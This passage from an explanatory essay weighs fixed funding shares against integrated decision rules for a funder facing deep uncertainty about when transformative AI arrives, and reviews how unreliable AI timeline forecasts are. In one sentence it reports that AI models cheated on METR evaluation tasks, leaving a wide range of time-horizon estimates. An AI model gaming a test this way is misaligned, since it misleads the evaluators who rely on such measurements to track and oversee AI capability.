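# Deep uncertainty about AI timelines and the case for fixed funding shares

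## How a funder can divide money when the arrival date of AI is unknown

Nobody knows when transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. An AI timeline is a view about when it will, usually expressed as a probability distribution over years. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some rough markers of transformative AI: it could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

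Not knowing when advanced AI will arrive makes it hard for philanthropists to divide money among existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Advanced AI competes for this money with other such risks, including pandemics and nuclear war, and how much each should get depends partly on when AI arrives.

One proposal is for a funder to stop trying to settle the arrival date and instead divide its budget into buckets, one for each view of AI timelines, with each bucket spent by the standards of its view. In the strict version, each bucket is a fixed share of the budget, which the funder sets in advance and does not change when opportunities change. Supporters argue that probabilities for the arrival date are too unreliable to use in a calculation, so a funder should insure against having the wrong model of the future. Critics agree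 that the probabilities are unreliable, but they reply that the funder then needs a better decision rule for the whole budget, and that there is no reason to expect such a rule to produce fixed shares.

### Why the date matters

Ord chose his threshold with planning in mind. Most plans should produce results before transformative AI arrives, and the upheaval will probably disrupt those that take longer.

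Work on pandemics and nuclear war often takes years to produce results. Suppose a funder backs an international laboratory-safety agreement that needs eight years of negotiation, and transformative AI arrives in year three. The grant will then do less good than it seemed likely to. If the transition has gone badly, safer laboratories in year eight will be little help, and if it has gone well, people may by then have far better ways of stopping an outbreak.

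How much to discount a slow project depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives before the project has an impact. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he applies a mild discount, giving the book 80% of the value he otherwise would. A funder who put that chance at 70% would give it only 30%, and the book would have to be very good to beat a quicker project.

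The opposite may be true for AI-safety work (research and policy intended to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe). If AI comes late, much of what a funder buys today could be outdated by then. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models, and that another nine years could bring different leading companies and a different US government. Money spent on work specific to today's AI systems or officials would then have done little.

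Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts AI-safety work by how soon it can have an effect. Governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, while growing the AI-safety community suits medium and long ones. A grant to train young safety researchers is therefore partly a bet that AI will arrive late.

How a funder divides money between timelines depends on how likely each one is and on its leverage, the good that a unit of resources does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. A funder can therefore think early arrival unlikely and still put most of the money there, or think it likely and put most of the money elsewhere. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* separates likelihood from leverage and argues that the usual case for the higher leverage of very short timelines leaves out major considerations on the other side.

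In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation's priorities would depend on whether AI arrived in 2032 or 2050. Asked which research on priorities she most wanted to see, she named forecasting that would help decide how much weight to give AI risk relative to other existential risks.

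### Credence, expected value and Knight's distinction

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a woman could run an ice-cream stall at a fair, which would earn £500 if the day is dry and lose £100 if it rains, and her credence in rain is 30%. The expected value of opening is 0.7 × £500 − 0.3 × £100 = £320, so she should open unless another use of her day has a higher expected value.

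The calculation depends on the 30%, so the source of that figure matters. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) describes two sound ways to get a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a building burning from first principles, but an insurer can estimate it from records of many buildings. Knight also gives the example of a champagne maker who loses a steady, known proportion of bottles to bursting each year. The maker treats the loss as a cost, like labour or materials, and it hardly matters whether the proportion is large or small.

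Knight used "risk" for cases where the probabilities can be measured and kept "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. He thought the two so different that measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty", "ambiguity" or "deep uncertainty" for a state in which no single probability distribution is well supported.

The arrival of transformative AI looks like uncertainty in Knight's sense. Insurers can group buildings because there are many similar ones, but forecasters have no record of when other civilisations built transformative AI. They have to reason from weaker analogies and trends, and informed people's estimates differ by decades.

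Knight accepted, though, that people sometimes have to act on probabilities they cannot measure. He imagined a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls. If the man had to bet on a draw, Knight conceded, he would have to act as though the two colors were equally likely. A funder is in the same position, because even holding money back is a choice that does better on some AI timelines than on others. So a funder who has shown that a probability is badly grounded still doesn't know what to do instead.

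### Three things people mean by "we don't know"

Discussions of AI timelines run together three kinds of ignorance that behave quite differently in a calculation.

**A wide but precise distribution** spreads belief over many outcomes while giving each a definite probability. A commuter who has caught the same unreliable bus for ten years may know that the wait ranges from one minute to forty and exceeds twenty minutes on one day in four. She can't predict tomorrow's wait, but she can calculate whether walking is worthwhile. Ord's own timeline is of this kind, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Despite its width, it is a single curve, from which he reads off the 1 in 5 he needs for the book. He calls the situation deeply uncertain, but on Knight's usage someone whose beliefs matched that curve exactly would face only risk.

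**An imprecise credence** is a belief represented by a set of probabilities with no member singled out. For example, someone asked whether a new restaurant in an unfamiliar town will still be open in five years might most honestly answer "somewhere between 20% and 70%." If pressed for a single figure, she would have to make one up. The vagueness is harmless if she would make the same decision at 20% and at 70%. Otherwise, expected-value calculations using different probabilities in that range will give her conflicting answers.

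**Model uncertainty** is the possibility that whatever produced a probability is itself wrong. For example, a satellite navigation system might predict arrival at 5.40, accurate to within five minutes, using a map that predates a bridge closure. That margin is correct given the map but useless if the bridge is shut. Widening it to ten minutes would not address the driver's doubt, which is about the map.

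Model uncertainty can sometimes be turned into ordinary risk. A driver who thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge is shut, and knows that the detour takes an hour, can include both in a wider distribution of travel times. Ord does something similar with expert disagreement when he suggests that one could do a lot worse than mix three forecasters' curves into one. This works as long as the driver has some idea what happens if her map is wrong. Otherwise, she has only a range of travel times, with no probabilities attached. The argument for buckets depends on funders being in that position, because if they lacked only a narrow forecast, they could use a wide distribution to calculate expected value.

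### Worldview diversification

Philanthropic funders have reserved money for rival views before. In *Worldview Diversification*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) set out the practice for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he co-founded. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the global poor, another farm animal welfare, and another the reduction of global catastrophic risks. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

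Karnofsky was explicit that uncertainty between worldviews is partly about facts, partly about morality and partly about method, including how to handle uncertainty itself. His example of caged hens involves all three. The claim that campaigns aimed at companies spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar is a factual estimate. How much a hen's suffering counts beside a human's is a moral question, and a decisive one. On his figures, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a top global-health charity if a year of a hen's life counts equally with a year of a human's, and no good if hens do not suffer in a way that matters. Whether anyone should multiply such guesses together is a question of method. Karnofsky observed that most of the inputs would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and that it is unclear how much weight such a calculation deserves.

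That complaint also applies to AI timelines, and the mixture is what makes a timeline view look like a candidate for a bucket. People who disagree about when AI will arrive rarely differ over a single fact. Cotra separated disagreements that come from knowing more about some input, from building a better model of part of the world, and from differing intuitions about how much weight to give each consideration. In her experience, most of the large and persistent disputes about AI timelines are about weights, and they come with dozens of other differences in background assumptions and outlook. Someone expecting AI in five years and someone expecting it in forty may be using different methods of forming a belief, which is part of what Karnofsky meant by a worldview.

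The fit is imperfect because disagreements about timelines mostly lack the moral component that makes animals and humans so hard to compare. Two funders with identical values can hold opposite timelines, and one of them will eventually turn out to be wrong. Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying in the 2016 essay (steeply falling returns within each cause, fairness between value systems and the worth of keeping options open, among others) also concern broad causes, not forecasts. He said explicitly that diversification does not mean an even division. In practice, he wrote, the foundation tended to fund each cause until returns fell off sharply or the money would clearly do better elsewhere, which is a looser rule than a fixed share.

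Open Philanthropy, the best-known practitioner of worldview diversification, had not formally extended the approach to AI timelines, at least in early 2021. During Cotra's session, a participant called EdoArad asked how far the foundation divided its capital into buckets within its main cause areas, giving short and long AI timelines as an example. Cotra answered that it had no "firmly-articulated" divisions beyond its three broad worldviews. One of these centred on the long-term future, one on people alive now, and one gave substantial weight to animals. She said that grants within a worldview could still differ on qualities that are hard to quantify, such as the strength of feedback or the risk of self-delusion, and that these could affect how much a grant received. She did not rule out informal balancing between short and long timelines.

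### An invented example

A small example makes it possible to check each step of the argument for buckets. All its numbers are invented.

A funder has a budget of 1 and gives a share s to AI-safety work and the rest, 1 − s, to work on other risks, namely pandemics and nuclear war. Per unit of budget, AI-safety work is worth 12 if transformative AI comes early, before some agreed year, and 0 otherwise. Other-risk work is worth 8 if AI comes late and 0 otherwise. The zeros are a harsh simplification, since pandemic preparedness is of some use on almost any timeline, but they make the trade-off easier to see. Returns are constant, so the last tenth of the budget does as much good as the first. The figures 12 and 8 represent leverage, and p represents likelihood, the funder's credence that AI will arrive early.

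The funder can narrow p only to between 20% and 70%, with 45% as the best guess. Such a range could arise if a forecasting model gives 40% and the funder thinks the model has a 50% chance of being sound. If the model is unsound, the right figure could be anything from 0 to 100%. The sound case contributes half of 40%, or 20 points, and the unsound case adds between 0 and 50 points, which gives 20% to 70%. If the funder treats the unsound case as even odds, as Knight's ignorant bettor did, that case adds 25 points, which gives the best guess of 45%.

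The expected value of a split is the value in each case weighted by its probability:

EV = p × 12s + (1 − p) × 8(1 − s)

Rearranged, this is

EV = 8(1 − p) + s(20p − 8)

The share s appears only in the last term, so the total rises with s when 20p − 8 is positive and falls when it is negative. The funder should therefore choose s = 1 in the first case and s = 0 in the second. The two uses of the money have equal expected value when 20p = 8, which gives a break-even probability of p = 8/(12 + 8) = 40%.

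| Credence in early arrival | All to AI-safety work | Half to each | All to other-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 45% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

At the best guess of 45%, spending the entire budget on AI-safety work has the higher expected value, 5.4 against 4.4 for the alternative. An even split falls halfway between the two, so it is only a best choice at a probability of exactly 40%, where all splits are equally good. Under constant returns, a funder who maximises expected value with one definite probability has no reason to diversify.

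The calculation commits the whole budget to one side on thin evidence. The best guess is only 5 points above the break-even probability, within a range 50 points wide. If other-risk work were worth 10 instead of 8, the break-even probability would be 10/22, a little over 45%, and the whole budget would move to the other side. In the example with the forecasting model, the model's own figure is 40%, exactly break-even. The best guess is higher only because the funder assumed even odds for the case she knew nothing about.

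Someone who looks at that and feels that an all-or-nothing answer cannot be right has felt the pull of the argument for buckets.

### The argument for buckets, and the reply

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The best use of money for reducing existential risk depends on when transformative AI arrives.
2. No single probability for early arrival is well supported. Credible values cover a wide range, and the model behind any one of them may be wrong.
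3. Expected value needs a single probability, and within the credible range its verdict flips from one use of the money to the other.
4. So expected value cannot reliably guide the division of the budget.
5. A funder without a reliable guide should insure against the favoured model being wrong, by making sure that some of the money does good whichever view of AI timelines is right.
6. Giving each view its own share, fixed in advance and spent by that view's standards, provides this insurance.
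7. So a funder should divide the budget into fixed shares, one for each view of AI timelines.

Steps 1 to 3 are true in the example because the set-up makes them true. Whether they hold for real AI timelines depends on evidence about forecasts, and that evidence is poor enough to take step 2 seriously. The reply can grant all of this, since it disputes what comes after step 3.

Step 4 concludes too quickly that, because one number is unreliable, calculation cannot guide the choice. The funder in the example still knows that the credence lies between 20% and 70% and that the stakes are 12 and 8. An integrated decision rule uses every view, with its probabilities and stakes, to set one allocation of the whole budget. Some rules of this kind work on the entire range of credences and do not need a best guess. They may well split the money, so the critic of buckets does not object to insurance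 as such and can accept step 5.

Most of the disagreement is over the word "fixed" in step 6. Suppose a new research programme doubles the value of AI-safety work in the early case, from 12 to 24. The break-even probability falls to 8/32, or 25%, so AI-safety work is now the better choice across nearly the whole credible range. A funder with an integrated rule reconsiders the whole division using the new figure, while a funder with fixed shares of one half each goes on spending half on other risks. The need for insurance justifies holding some money back from the favoured view, but not holding back the same amount whatever the stakes.

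The funder also needs a way to set the size of the shares. If she reserves 45% of the budget for early arrival because that is her credence in it, she is relying on the number she was told to distrust in step 2. If she splits the budget in half because there are two views, the division depends on how she happened to count them. Adding a third camp that expects AI in the middle of the period would cut each share to a third, even though no fact about AI had changed.

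A defender of buckets can reply that the critic must choose a decision rule, and that rules designed for imprecise probabilities disagree with one another about cases as simple as this one. That is true, and it shows that the critic's alternative needs its own defence, but it doesn't explain why a share should stay the same size when the opportunities change.

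## How unreliable forecasts of AI arrival are

The funder in the example could narrow the probability of early arrival only to between 20% and 70%. Real forecasters differ by a comparable amount. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. His essay for Forethought also reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, the small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median year for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" was 2030, so his probability of its arrival within five years was a little over one half.

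If "early" in the example means within five years, the break-even probability of 40% lies between Ord's and Kokotajlo's figures. The whole budget would go to pandemics and nuclear war under Ord's figure, and to AI safety under Kokotajlo's. Their disagreement doesn't yet show that no probability is well supported, because one of them may be better informed, or they may be forecasting different events.

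### What each group means by arrival

Forecasts of AI's arrival depend heavily on which event the forecasters are trying to date. Members of the AI Futures Project run a mathematical model of AI progress with their own assumptions, then adjust the results by judgement. The project's latest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, and by July 2026 about 1,900 people had done so on its question about the first general AI system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024),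 by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

| Forecasters | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
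| Metaculus, July 2026 | One AI system passes a set of tests, including a long conversation and the assembly of a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over the world if its aims were bad, and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

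The earliest date is for the narrowest event, an AI company replacing its own researchers with AI systems. That could happen while accountants and lawyers still outperform AI. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, one office occupation in which AI still lags humans is enough to delay the date. The Metaculus question also requires robotic skill, so a system could do all the world's desk work without meeting its criteria.

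Forecasts still differ widely after accounting for differences in definition. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as demanding as beating a 90th-percentile professional in every office job. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel puts the comparable event in 2050. Some panelists may have revised their forecasts since the spring, but only a very large revision would close the gap.

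The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI had reached this level was 80%. Someone who held both views would put the probability of arrival by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their overall median date would be later than 2050.

A funder must then convert any of these dates into the one that matters for a grant. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things that people call timelines, including the dates when an AI capability arrives, when it first affects the physical world, and when human decisions stop changing the outcome. He thinks automated AI research would lead quickly to the rest. Someone who doubts this could expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and still put transformative AI in the 2040s, so a forecast of the first event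 is of little use for pandemic grants without a second forecast of the delay.

### Two wordings, seven decades apart

Grace and colleagues got a stranger result from within a single population. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. They told both groups to think about what was feasible and to ignore whether society would adopt it.

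The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. In the previous year's survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart.

Part of the explanation may be that the researchers first asked the occupation group about particular jobs, such as surgery and truck driving, which could have reminded them of specific obstacles. People asked for the probability of arrival by a stated year also gave answers that implied later dates than people asked for the year matching a stated probability.

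Whatever the cause, respondents' answers evidently depend on how the question is worded. This is worse for a funder than ordinary disagreement, because a funder can compare the track records of two experts who disagree, but here the same kind of expert supports either date. The gap is smaller at the early end of the distribution, the part that bears on the funder's choice. The forecast probability reached 10% in 2027 when the question was about tasks and in 2037 when it was about occupations, a gap of ten years.

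### Dates that moved later and then earlier

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but the AI Futures Project moved its dates years later and then moved them back within a year.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating pace, was 2027 when his team began work on its scenario and 2028 when it published. In December 2025 the team rebuilt its model. The new version, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. The Japanese editor Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In August 2026,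 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly earlier dates. In November every member of the team forecast that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, an event for which Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The largest single cause was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In their August models, the chance of that happening by November had been very small, and less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive.

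The dates moved back in December because of an assumption that AI would give researchers only modest help before it could replace them. Eleven months later, METR's findings went against that assumption. A surprise of that size is also evidence about the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in August was 90% sure the model was sound, and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance of appearing if it was unsound. Once the speed-up appears, the sound case has weight 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and the unsound case 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so confidence in the model should fall from 90% to about 55%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

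The new evidence is too fragile to justify replacing the old confidence with equal confidence in 2027. METR measured the acceleration with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

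The choice matters a good deal. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, an overall figure of 1.9 gives roughly the 1.7 that alarmed the forecasters, while an overall figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher cited in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so the lower result was at the top of his range and hardly a shock.

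People outside METR and Anthropic can't determine which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The cause of the acceleration is disputed too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

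Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many of the people revising their forecasts were responding to evidence they should have used months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people in the AI-safety community still expected the most extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

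Metaculus's forecast of the wait for general AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, according to a chart from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. The median date then moved later during 2025 and 2026.

Some reported reversals are partly misreadings. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification by the AI Futures Project, newspapers compared the group's old modal dates with its new medians and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median falls well after it when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's mode was 2028 and his median 2030, so a reporter who compared the two would find a two-year delay even if Kokotajlo had not changed his mind.

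### What a trend line can and can't carry

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a measurement that METR introduced in 2025. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

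The estimated doubling time depends on which years the analyst includes. With an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A system with a 16-hour horizon would need about seven doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, which would take about 1.7 years at the faster pace and nearly 3.8 years at the slower one. Both trends fit their data, and a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether the recent pace will last.

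The horizons are less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler, a forum writer, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a doubling curve, that is only about 1.2 doublings, or three and a half months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

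Cheating caused a much larger swing. METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how many of the runs with cheating it counted as successes. The ends of that range are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at the faster rate and about two and a half years at the slower one. More testing would not narrow the range, because the dispute is over what should count as doing the task.

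AI's performance on benchmarks also differs from its performance in real work. Naam compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with records released by OpenAI and Google of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the records show AI completing tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam accepts that some gap was likely, since METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be up to ten times faster on a familiar problem. But he also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right about the growth, shifting the benchmark curve by a constant won't make it match real work. His data leave out Anthropic, the company at the centre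 of the November revisions, which had not published comparable records.

METR's November update points towards a similar worry. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some work but did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Judgement about which research to pursue may well be the last ability AI needs to automate AI research, so a trend in coding tasks could continue for years without AI automating that research, the event forecasters care about.

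Even a perfect trend line can't give an arrival date without an end point. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They also said that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, where he argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from a hundred to two hundred. Without such a scale, a claim that AI is improving steadily, or exponentially, partly reflects the choice of measure.

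### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks the right response to this uncertainty is to spread one's belief over both short and long timelines rather than choose between them. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that the peers who disagree with them see the matter more clearly. His second is that most of those peers have wide distributions themselves.

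Kokotajlo is Ord's best example, since he has a reputation for expecting AI very soon. His forecast in Ord's essay peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policy maker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI will arrive, which Ord thinks is a pretty good summary. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider.

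Individual forecasts of AI arrival cover a wide range of dates. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped heavily. Epoch AI also collected a set of leading estimates that year, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

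Ord argues that if experts disagree about when AI will arrive, a minister should take the range of credible dates seriously rather than adopt whichever one suits the government. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts say it might not.

Ord's argument from forecasters' disagreement is convincing against narrow ranges, but it does less to show where the middle of a wide range should be. Several of the forecasters he cites use the same METR measurements and read one another's work, so their views are not independent, and their curves may overlap partly because they share sources. Forecast dates have also moved since he wrote. Kokotajlo now expects a good part of what his earlier median placed in 2030 to happen in 2027, so a funder who copied his curve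 from Ord's essay would already have an outdated one.

### What the forecasters got right

The forecasts still have some value. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judges that it largely came true. He is only one forecaster, and people now quote him partly because he did well, so his success overstates how accurate forecasters are in general. Still, someone guessing at random would have been very unlikely to write such an accurate account.

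Over a longer period, most groups' forecasts also moved in the same direction. The date by which AI researchers expected machines to do every task came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the wait forecast on Metaculus shrank by a factor of ten. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, which notes that people who used to say there was no sign of human-level AI within 30 years now call 10 to 20 years a long timeline. Between 2023 and Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's distribution moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, as one would hope if both were learning from the same events. Kokotajlo's has since moved earlier again in the November revisions.

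Some of the errors ran consistently in one direction, so they can be corrected. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Greenblatt's estimate for 2026 and the AI Futures Project's August figures were probably too low as well. A funder could move the panel's benchmark forecasts earlier by roughly the amount they have missed by before.

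That correction is harder to apply to the arrival date. Experts can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when AI will transform the economy if scores are a weaker guide to real work than people assume, and Naam's figures suggest that they are. A funder who adjusts the panel's forecasts because it has underestimated benchmark scores should also adjust for how much those scores overstate performance on real work. The first adjustment makes the expected arrival earlier and the second makes it later, and nobody has measured their net effect.

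### Which findings call for a range of probabilities

Much of this unreliability is wide uncertainty, which a single probability distribution can express, as Kokotajlo's does. A forecast can also include METR's confidence intervals, ErnestScribbler's allowance for human times, and any systematic error of known size. It can account for the swings in the dates up to a point, since a forecaster who has seen a median jump by three years in three months should expect more jumps and widen the distribution. Whether a wide distribution is an obstacle to calculating expected value is a separate question.

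The disagreement between groups is different, because a funder has to decide how much weight each one deserves. Take Ord's 20% for the next five years, and treat Kokotajlo's figure at the time as 50%. If the funder gives Kokotajlo a weight of w and Ord the rest, the combined probability is

p = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.2 + 0.3w

The combined probability reaches the example's break-even point of 40% when the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast is two-thirds. If his figure has since risen to, say, 80%, the necessary weight drops to one-third. Ord's suggestion of mixing the experts' curves gives a precise answer once the weights are chosen, but the experts' track records are too short and too few to determine them. A careful funder could defend a weight of one-quarter or three-quarters, and these lead to opposite funding decisions.

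The gap between researchers' dates for the automation of tasks and of occupations also supports using imprecise credences. The researchers' answers conflict, so at least some of them don't reflect a settled belief about automation, and nobody had any reason to believe the average of the two dates. The scoring of cheating, the unknown time horizon at which coding becomes fully automatic, and the choice between METR's 1.4 and 1.9 also support imprecise credences. In each case a forecaster has to pick one treatment to produce a probability, and the evidence so far permits more than one.

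A funder has good grounds to reject a five-year probability of 1%, given the trends and the direction in which experts have been wrong, and one of 99%, given how weakly AI performs on work that needs judgement. A range of roughly 20% to 70%, as in the example, seems defensible, though choosing its exact ends takes as much judgement as choosing a best guess within it. The range also depends on the cut-off date. Ord gives arrival within a century a probability of 90%, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 80% for a demanding version of it before 2100, so forecasters nearly agree about a cut-off that distant. They disagree most about the next five to ten years, when most grants for laboratory safety or arms control would have to produce results.

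## From unreliable probabilities to distrust of a single expected value

In the invented example, a unit of budget does 20p − 8 more good in AI-safety work than in work on pandemics and nuclear war, where p is the funder's credence in early arrival. That difference is −4 when p is 20%, +1 at her best guess of 45% and +6 at 70%. The better use of the money therefore changes at 40%, which is within the range she finds credible. Defenders of buckets conclude that she shouldn't act on an expected value computed from any single probability in that range, even her best guess.

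An unreliable probability justifies that conclusion only when the credible probabilities lie on both sides of the break-even point. The woman with the ice-cream stall expects to make money unless the chance of rain is above five in six, so she should still open even if her 30% forecast is 50 points too low. If AI-safety work were worth 40 in the early case instead of 12, the funder's break-even probability would be 8/48, or about 17%, and every credence from 20% to 70% would favour AI safety.

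### Poorly grounded inputs

Karnofsky's complaint about poorly grounded inputs applied to the values of outcomes as well as their probabilities. Suppose the funder's leverage figures, 12 and 8, could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. AI-safety work would then be worth between 6 and 24, and other-risk work between 4 and 16. The break-even probability could be as low as 4/28, or 14%, and as high as 16/22, or 73%. If p were between 20% and 70%, the funder couldn't be sure which use of the money was better even if she knew p exactly.

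Karnofsky still used expected value. He wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, which means accepting a large chance of achieving nothing if the expected good is high enough. He pointed out that a philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no special penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. But he doubted that the enormous advantages produced by some calculations were real. Once he allowed for uncertainty about the whole method of modelling expected value, he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He admitted that he found this uncertainty hard to model formally.

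That judgement gives less support to buckets than it seems to. If both uses of the money have about the same expected value and returns are constant, every division of the budget is about equally good, including giving everything to one side, so the funder has no reason to prefer dividing the money to concentrating it.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of arrival

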